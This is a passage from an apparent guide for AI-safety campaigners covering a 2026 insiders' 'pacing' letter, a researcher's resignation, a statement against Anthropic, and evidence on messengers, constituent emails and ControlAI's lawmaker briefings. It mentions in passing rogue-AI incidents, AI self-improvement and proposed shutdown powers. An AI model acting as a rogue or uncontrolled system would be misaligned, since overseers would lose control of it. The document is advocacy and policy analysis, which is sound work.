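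Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,224 on the next. On the first day, 267 people signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. One count in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A much larger share of the best-known people in the workforce signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

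The wording explains much of that success. Zvi points out that the drafters asked for preparation rather than a slowdown, wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not explicitly mention the threat of extinction. Employees who thought it was too early for a slowdown could still sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

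The distinction disappeared in the first day's news coverage. Gold (2026) opened CNN's report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Anyone drafting a careful statement should assume that reporters will replace its most carefully chosen verb with a simpler one, and should ask potential signers whether they would accept the simpler wording.

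OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support was useful news for a government because it suggested that two of the largest companies would not fight the proposal. But it made the letter weaker as testimony, because employees who sign something their employer helped write are hardly speaking against its interests.

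The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) collected critics' immediate objections to the insiders' request. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies could simply stop. Others suspected established firms of wanting rules that would keep out newcomers.

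The signers had a fair answer to Sinofsky, which was that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. But that doesn't explain why the chief executives among them didn't make the promise that the group Stop the AI Race asks for, to pause if the others do. Robert O'Callahan, then an engineer at Google, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signer he knew was sincere. He later resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, as Zvi reported, and his resignation is better evidence of sincerity than his assurance.

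Few if any changes can be traced to the letter alone. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause on 4 June, and the break-in had already alarmed Washington. The letter's clearest influence may be on other people's wording. On 3 September, the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California safety laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" and cited the recent incidents, but didn't mention the letter. While the employees had asked the government to go first, the sponsors asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it.

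### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks after the letter, one researcher drew far more attention than all of its signers had. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

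Expertise can't explain that number. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon with earlier insiders who had said much the same. Jan Leike, a far more senior researcher, drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma drew about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

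Sharma is the most useful comparison, because he left the same company with a similar warning seven months before Coxon. Between the two resignations, the Hugging Face break-in happened and most Americans turned against new data centres. Lichtenberg mainly credits this timing for Coxon's reach. He adds that once a claim starts to spread, people can take its popularity as evidence that it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

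Coxon did have two advantages as a speaker. First, he gave up money by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Second, he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but expected that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. That admission narrows his accusation and probably makes him more believable.

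His other advantage was that people still at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. Their support made it hard for Anthropic to present Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer. The company did not dispute the danger in its reply. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

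Lambert noted on Interconnects that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting his announcement, and suspected that he had also asked advocacy groups to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal practice and thinks Coxon is sincere. Speakers can arrange press coverage in advance and still be honest, but they should expect questions about it.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week, but the leadership showed little sign of hurrying. The House had four working days left before the election. Even so, the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by company staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), and it drew in lawmakers who seldom spoke about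 AI.

He almost certainly didn't cause several of that week's events that appear to be his doing. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after the resignation, but the legislature had already passed it. Six members of the House had proposed a federal audit bill in July, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, told reporters that month that he had been working on AI legislation for quite a while. ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta called for slower development within days of Coxon's post. That would be a sharp change for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had complained in July that rival companies' talk was full of doom, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had been talking about pacing since the summer.

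Coxon's most plausible effects were that week's jumps in salience and PauseAI sign-ups. The speaker of New York City's council also asked him to testify in October alongside representatives of the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Coxon's message did not work on everyone. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, so a campaign that wanted the lawmaker's vote would have done better to send someone who talked about the committee.

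### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published the "MisAnthropic Statement", which the Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

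According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause by itself if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic told investors in its filing that having each version of Claude help build the next could be a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York.

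The list of signers attracted as much notice as the charges. It included Nobel laureates, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that it also included Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous champion of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. A coalition of people who disagree about nearly everything else gets coverage because it is surprising. But these signers could agree only on a verdict about one company. They asked readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power in November, whereas the July signers had asked a named government for something specific. Some of the November signers also had interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

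Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National for its article *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Two months earlier, it had answered Coxon by pointing to its responsible scaling policy, which the November signers said the company had weakened. The share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If the signers hoped to frighten investors away, they failed, though nobody knows what the price would have been without the statement.

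### People the audience already knows

The best field experiments on speakers come from public health. Most of them show that a familiar speaker can work, but not that she works better than anyone else. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, doctors and nurses recorded short videos asking Americans to stay at home. Breza, Stanford and colleagues ran the videos as Facebook advertisements in some 800 counties (*Effects of a Large-Scale Social Media Advertising Campaign on Holiday Travel and COVID-19 Infections*, 2021). The advertisements covered three-quarters of the postcode areas in about half of the counties, chosen at random, and a quarter of the postcode areas in the rest. The campaign reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

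In the three days before each holiday, people in the heavily covered counties travelled about 1 percentage point less. In the postcode areas that got the videos, recorded infections over the following weeks were 3.5% lower than elsewhere. The videos did not detectably change the share of people who left home on the holiday itself. The effects on travel and infections were small, but each video took only a few seconds of a viewer's attention. The comparison areas got no advertisement, so an actor reading the same words might have been as effective.

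Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) varied the speaker's race in *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages*. About 18,000 Black and white Americans watched videos about COVID-19 by Black or white doctors, or videos on another subject. The doctors' videos improved people's knowledge of the disease, but the doctor's race made no clear difference. A campaign shouldn't assume that a speaker has to match the audience on the most visible trait.

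Being respected is also different from being good at spreading news, as two trials in India showed. In the first, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019, *Using Gossips to Spread Information*) told a few people in each of 213 villages about a free raffle that anyone could enter by phone. Villages where they told elders produced about 7 calls on average, compared with about 8 where they told randomly chosen people and nearly 12 where they told people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

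In the second trial, across 521 villages, the researchers passed on information about monthly vaccination camps. About 22% more children got vaccinated each month in villages where the named spreaders received the information than in villages where random residents did. Telling people whom villagers had named as trustworthy worked no better than telling random residents. Unlike a warning about AI, the information was simple and uncontroversial. Still, a campaign that goes straight to the bishop or the head of the chamber of commerce may be choosing someone people trust over someone who is good at spreading information.

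On a politically divided subject, people seem willing to listen to a speaker from their own side. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change Through Targeted Advertising*, tested a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman and a climate scientist who is an evangelical Christian. In surveys of 1,600 people, Republicans' acceptance that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful rose by several percentage points. The trial had no matching group that saw the same arguments from liberal speakers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the choice of speakers.

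An admired leader can also lose authority by taking up a cause that followers dislike. After Pope Francis published his encyclical on the environment in 2015, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans for *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?*. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical were no more worried about climate change than those who had not, and they rated the pope as less credible on the subject. This was a survey rather than an experiment, so conservatives who already disliked the pope's views may have been more likely to hear about the encyclical.

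Friends may be the most effective messengers, at least for getting people to do something they already half intend to do. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, matched users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with their friends' faces than among people who saw no reminder. The reminder without the faces had no effect.

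Personal messages may do much more. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout in the 2018 US Midterm Elections*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) studied an app that helped people text their friends about voting. They estimated that a text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, though their data were consistent with anything from 1.2 to 15.3. Voting is familiar and has a deadline, so the effect may be smaller when people ask friends to phone a senator about AI audits, which is a stranger request and a bigger favor.

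### Whom people trust about AI

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a field experiment that varies who delivers a warning about AI and measures what listeners do. The small tests of articles about AI risk compared different authors, but each had written a different article, so the tests can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the article. Campaigners have to rely on polls and on research about other topics.

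Polls show that AI companies start with little trust. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. Among the public, 62% also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. In polling that Zvi relayed in the autumn of 2026, the heads of AI companies were even less popular than politicians.

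Edelman's *2024 Trust Barometer*, a survey in 28 countries, asked whom people trust to tell the truth about new technologies. Scientists and "someone like me" tied at 74%, which would support pairing a researcher with a neighbour in a campaign. But people were rating categories, and their trust in scientists may not extend to a stranger who argues for a particular view at a town meeting. Company insiders can also be credible to people who distrust the company, since distrust of Anthropic may make someone more willing to believe a person who has just left it.

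*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is the most ambitious attempt so far to recruit trusted messengers on AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. For lawmakers, this range of endorsers is a sign that the issue isn't partisan.

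An endorsement only adds an organisation's name, however, and few teachers will ever read the declaration. The trials described above tested people who spoke to somebody. The list of endorsements will be worth more if the teachers' union discusses AI at its branch meetings, or if a pastor whose denomination signed raises the issue with a congressman in his congregation. A campaign can easily check whether this is happening by asking ten members of an endorsing organisation if they have heard their leaders mention it.

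### Choosing and briefing a speaker

Suppose that the group from the last section wants someone to speak to the state senator before her committee votes on the audit bill.

1. *Find out what is holding her back.* If the senator doubts that the danger is real, she needs to hear from someone who has tested or built these systems. If she believes it but thinks that her voters don't care, another professor won't help and the nurse might. When she has both doubts, send both people and let each stick to what they know.

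2. *Ask for names instead of guessing.* Banerjee and colleagues' method costs a few conversations. Ask a dozen people in the district who makes sure that everybody hears when something is happening, and write down the names that come up more than once. For the senator herself, ask a former staffer or a local party volunteer whose calls she returns.

3. *Look for interests before an opponent does.* Ask about employers, shares, research grants and old posts. Most of these are harmless if the speaker mentions them in the first minute and embarrassing if a reporter finds them. Current employees of AI companies should take independent legal advice before they speak, and the group should never ask them for confidential material.

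4. *Brief her on the facts and leave the sentences to her.* Two pages are enough. They should contain the request, the few facts that support it with their sources, the best objection, and an honest note of what experts dispute. Then ask her why she agreed to do this. Her answer is usually a better opening than anything the group could write, and the senator has probably had the group's version by email already.

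5. *Rehearse once, with someone who knows nothing about AI.* Correct mistakes of fact and leave the style alone, including the parts that a communications officer would cut. The nurse also needs to be comfortable saying that she doesn't know how a model works and that the engineer beside her does. If she starts to sound like the group's website, take the briefing away from her for a few days.

6. *Let her disagree with the group.* She may want audits and think a treaty absurd. She should feel free to say so if the senator asks, because a speaker who hides her real opinion gives up the honesty that made her worth inviting.

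7. *Warn her about the attention.* Strangers picked over Coxon's account details and his personal life within days of his post. A nurse at a committee hearing will face nothing on that scale, but she should know who in the group will answer the phone if a reporter or an angry patient rings.

8. *Check what the senator's office remembers.* A week later, ask the staffer what the visitor wanted. If he remembers a charming nurse but can't name the bill, the group chose the right person and forgot to make the request clear. If he can name the bill but thinks the group wrote her lines, the next speaker needs a shorter briefing.

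## Reaching lawmakers: constituent messages and direct briefings

A campaign can seek a lawmaker's vote by asking her constituents to contact her or by sending its own staff to brief her. The experiments favour constituent messages, but ControlAI has relied mainly on briefings in its British campaign, the best documented of any AI safety group's.

### Inside a lawmaker's office

The state senator who will vote on the audit bill probably doesn't read most of her own email. A junior staffer or intern opens it and looks for an address, because the office mainly serves people in her district. He then records the subject and the writer's position. If 300 people have sent the same text, he can log the messages as a batch and send everyone the same reply. A message in the writer's own words takes longer, because he has to read it to find out what the writer wants. If the writer asks something the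 standard reply doesn't cover, he may pass the message to the colleague who handles technology.

Phone calls mostly end up in the same tally. Whoever answers writes down the caller's name, town and opinion. Paper letters arrive more slowly, especially in Congress, where security staff screen the post. A visitor can talk to someone who can ask questions, though usually a staffer rather than the senator.

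British lawmakers have even less help. García Martínez (2025), who leads ControlAI's briefings in Britain, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a typical MP has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' own problems. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, and some have no staff.

A reply from a legislator's office may mean very little. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report that when lobbyists for colleges emailed state legislators about student aid and grants, several offices sent a form letter that thanked the lobbyist for "sharing your views" and praised education without taking a position.

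Campaigners usually say that personal messages count for more than form letters because they take effort. Someone who spends an hour on a letter will probably remember the answer at the next election, while 300 identical emails mainly show that an organisation has a large mailing list. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, adds that lawmakers' offices often treat one personal letter or visit as a sign that other people share the worry but haven't written.

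### What staff say and what changes votes

In surveys, over 90% of congressional staff agree with campaigners that a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help to sway an undecided member, according to 80,000 Hours. Staff know their offices well, but because answering constituents is part of their job, they are unlikely to tell a researcher that the messages make no difference. The figure also applies only to undecided members, and on many bills there are hardly any.

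Daniel Bergan, who studies communication at Michigan State University, measured votes instead. In his first experiment, published in 2009, volunteers emailed randomly chosen state legislators in New Hampshire about an upcoming bill. Each legislator got about three messages. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that recommends the tactic, the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points.

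Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested constituent phone calls in Michigan, where a coalition was campaigning in 2011 for a law requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill, asked if they would speak to their legislator, and connected those who agreed. Each legislator was randomly assigned to get no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 over two weeks. Those who got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

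Legislators who received 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who received 22. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most subjects that a handful of calls is enough. A group with 60 callers should therefore have 20 call each of three undecided committee members instead of having all 60 call one.

These calls were hardly personal, since the firm's script only had people give their names and urge the legislator to support the bill. Neither experiment compared personal messages with identical ones, so the advice to write in your own words rests on what staff say and on common sense. It is still worth following because it takes so little effort.

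Politicians' claims about phone calls deserve similar caution. In the part of his 2009 paper reposted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan expected calls and visits to work better than email, partly because polls showed that legislators paid more attention to them. But when he tested calls, their estimated effect was smaller than that of his emails. The states and bills were different, so this doesn't prove that email is better.

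An AI campaign should expect an effect of less than 12 points. In Michigan, bullying got little press coverage, the parties hadn't taken clear positions on the bill, and few groups lobbied against it. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised or polarising issues. Michigan also has only 148 state legislators, so the result probably depends on about a dozen votes on a single bill. A state audit bill resembles the Michigan case far more than a federal ban on superintelligence does, but even the audit bill will face paid opponents.

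### Why lobbyists' briefings had no effect

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018 to test how legislators respond to an advocate. In the first, a disabled veteran briefed randomly chosen legislators in a Southern state on bills to help veterans. He had interned there and hosted a public-access television show on which he interviewed legislators. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him in person in their offices. They were no more likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators who weren't briefed.

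The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with about 200 legislators. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, sent some of them research on student aid or grants for colleges and asked for a supportive tweet. The research made no detectable difference, and no legislators tweeted in the last experiment.

The same facts did raise support when someone else presented them. In the Southern state, a staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the veteran's briefing to a different random group. The researchers estimate that this raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the fact that he had by chance been assigned some of the more popular ones. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from people who want something.

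The constituents in Bergan's study also wanted something from legislators, but they were voters. A legislator can learn about her own district from a constituent's call in a way she can't from a research paper. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's staffer didn't win support for the group's bill, while there was some sign that calls from constituents did.

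The experiments also measured different things. A legislator who turns up for a vote has to choose a side, so a little persuasion may be enough. Cosponsoring a bill or tweeting about it is an extra task that most legislators never do. In the third experiment, only 2.4% of legislators who had not received the research tweeted their support. The advocates also got involved only after the bills had been written. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may do more earlier, when a few people are deciding what a bill will contain.

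For the audit bill, this suggests that constituents should ask for the senator's vote. The group should take its facts to the committee's own researchers, whom the senator has less reason to distrust.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI relies mainly on face-to-face briefings, the method that failed for the veteran. Its staff meet lawmakers, explain the danger of superintelligence and ask them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, about three staff had gathered 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings. lgonza and a co-author compiled these figures for *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns.

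The process has five steps.

1. *Cold outreach.* ControlAI began without a single contact in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for lawmakers who were interested in AI, which was slow, and then found that writing to everyone worked better than she had expected. She follows up again and again, because a busy office answers whatever is at the top of the inbox when somebody has a free moment. Nobody has been angry about it, and a few people have thanked her.

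2. *A briefing.* It lasts about 45 minutes, and two staff usually attend. Most lawmakers know AI only from occasional use of a chatbot. García Martínez doesn't open by telling them that AI might kill everyone. She hands over the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the names under it, including those of the heads of the companies building the technology. Then she explains that engineers grow these systems from data rather than writing them line by line, and so don't really understand how they work.

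3. *A request to sign.* The statement has three parts. It notes that leading scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

4. *A public stance.* Signing is public, and ControlAI encourages signatories to go further by speaking in debates or writing op-eds.

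5. *Parliamentary action.* Supporters ask ministers questions, call debates and propose changes to bills. The House of Lords held two debates that dealt with superintelligence in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium.

Early on, several MPs and staffers warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Lawmakers later signed it, and García Martínez concludes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that advocates shouldn't drop a central message because a few people dislike it. She is right, but the wording also helped. The statement only reports what experts have said about extinction, so a lawmaker can sign it without making a prediction, and it doesn't mention a ban.

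Signatories can also want quite different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Many people who fear a race to superintelligence would not want another country to join it.

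By May 2025, ControlAI had met about 70 lawmakers, and about a third of them had signed. A year later it had met 160, and about 48.5% had signed. This implies that roughly 60% of the later 90 signed. The true rise may be smaller, since some of the first 70 probably signed months after their briefing.

García Martínez credits the growing list of names. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to go first. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. She also mentions other causes, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

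The rate leaves out what seem to be many lawmakers who signed without a briefing. Since 48.5% of 160 is about 78, nearly 50 of the 125 must have signed by email or in person before a meeting had begun. That fits her account of support spreading between colleagues. But the published count has grown more slowly than it did in the first year. It passed 100 around December 2025 and took five more months to reach 125. At the end of July, Ahmed still reported "more than 125".

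One possible reason briefings worked for ControlAI but failed for the veteran is that ControlAI wrote to everyone and met those who said yes, who may already have been worried. The veteran had to meet almost everyone he was randomly assigned. Briefings may also work better on a new subject, when lawmakers haven't yet heard the other side. ControlAI could test these explanations in the next country it enters by randomly choosing which lawmakers to approach first and comparing them with the rest six months later.

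### From signatures to law

The campaign's first attempt to change a law was amendment NC12, which ControlAI helped to draft. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed it in March 2026 as an addition to a government bill on cyber security, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the amendment would have let ministers take the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also have required data centre operators to practise for such an emergency and the government to report every six months on possible causes, including superintelligent AI.

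The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposed changes, and Sobel spoke. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three of the other changes and rejected them all. MPs did not vote on NC12, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" there, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported. The government rejected the proposal, arguing that Britain can't simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them abroad, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

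In October, however, ministers proposed an AI clause of their own for the same bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI can't claim much of the credit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported incidents with their own models that summer, and any government might have wanted such powers afterwards.

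ControlAI had meanwhile drafted a far more demanding proposal, a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Sobel introduced it on 8 September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to Britain's security rather than by how the system works. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Even after the Hugging Face break-in, this request drew fewer names than the milder statement, which 93 members of the two houses had signed in May.

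Burnham's position had shifted somewhat by the end of the year. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, he warned of AI that could build itself without human control, set up a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement on four guardrails, none of which is a ban on superintelligence. He had formed this view after talking to the heads of AI companies and to the government's AI Security Institute, which had briefed him on the growing risks. As with the veterans' bills, someone already working for the government was well placed to persuade him.

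ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, but a government with a majority usually decides which amendments pass, and companies have much better access to its ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job, and lgonza doesn't treat them as proof of undue influence. Still, a backbencher convinced by a briefing has to persuade a minister who may have met with a company such as Google that week.

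### Emails compared with briefings

ControlAI also gives the public a tool for writing to lawmakers. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits those emails with 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for about every two briefings.

The gap is much smaller when measured in hours, because a briefing takes far more work than an email. Three people worked for 16 months to get 125 signatures, which is about eight working days, or 60 hours, per signature. If an email takes three minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 of them take 50 to 100 hours. By this rough measure, the two routes take about the same amount of time, but ControlAI pays for its 60 hours, while volunteers write the emails a few minutes at a time.

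The count also credits emails only when a lawmaker signed because of them. García Martínez writes that emails from constituents made the problem more salient to MPs as the campaign grew. But if an MP gets eleven emails about superintelligence, then accepts a meeting and signs, her signature counts as a success for the briefing. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, so emails had little chance of winning their signatures, which make up more than a third of the total. The figure of 5 to 10 is also only an estimate.

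Neither constituent messages nor direct briefings have been shown to change a vote on AI. Bergan's experiments measured votes on other issues and found that three emails or 22 calls could be enough to change them, so thousands of emails may have effects that a list of signatures doesn't capture. Messages are the easy choice for a group with no paid staff, because it can start sending them this week. ControlAI has reason to use both methods, and would learn more if it recorded which MPs had heard from constituents before they agreed to meet.

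### How ControlAI compares with eight other campaigns

The comparison study concludes that ControlAI recruited lawmakers at or near the fastest pace of any campaign it compared, with fewer resources. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this and publish their numbers, so readers can check the conclusion.

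It depends heavily on counting every kind of lawmaker together. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. Four of the campaigns can be compared on MPs alone:

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
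| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask | Motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI was therefore no faster than Zero Hour at winning over MPs, and much slower than the other two. Its 16-month figure may also be too low, because lgonza counts from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September.

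ControlAI did have a harder start than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the campaign launched. When ControlAI began, lgonza knew of only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. Getting the support of 46 MPs in 16 months from that position is impressive, though not a record.

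The other five campaigns are too different from ControlAI's to be of much use as comparisons. Greenpeace's Climate Vote, for example, collected pledges from voters, and another campaign signed up local councillors. But one of the five shows how many supporters a campaign can lose in an election. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of more than 130 MPs in one party and had 49 left after the 2024 election. ControlAI's supporters come from several parties, which should protect it from a loss that large, but it will still have to replace some of them after every election.

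The most successful campaign in the set, the Big Ask, relied on constituents. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, nearly 500 for each MP who signed the motion. Signing a motion is easy for an MP, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. The letters weren't the only reason for this success, since Friends of the Earth also had well over 100 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and a rock star's support. Still, the campaign gives ControlAI's supporters a reason to hesitate before concluding from this study that briefings are the better route.

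### Canada, the United States and easier access

ControlAI has repeated its method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, says its work led to a series of hearings by a parliamentary committee, a more public result than most of ControlAI's signatures. Witnesses included Miotti, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

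Progress in the United States is harder to judge. The equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months. By early 2026, people in the United States and Britain had also sent lawmakers over 160,000 messages through ControlAI's tools. Most of these must have gone to American offices, since the British total was little more than 10,000. ControlAI hasn't published how many American lawmakers the messages persuaded. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties.

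Campaigners in the United States face a large professional lobby. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. She also quotes an American advocate who found that many lawmakers' offices lacked basic facts. In December 2024, at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Four months later, the director of one district office asked for something explaining what a data centre was.

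By the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, meetings were much easier to get. An observer quoted by Zvi said that most senators at the hearing on rogue AI already knew the details of several incidents, and that one asked whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar. He was ready to act when the news broke, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence.

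Lawmakers like these need to know what to do, so a campaign that brings them a short, workable bill will be more useful than one that only raises the alarm. Easy access to them may not last, so a group should use the weeks after an incident to get commitments it can hold them to later.

### Writing or calling

1. Give your name and full address first, and contact only people who represent you.
2. Name the bill, the vote and the date. "Please vote for the AI audit bill in committee on 12 March" is easy to log. A request to take AI seriously isn't.
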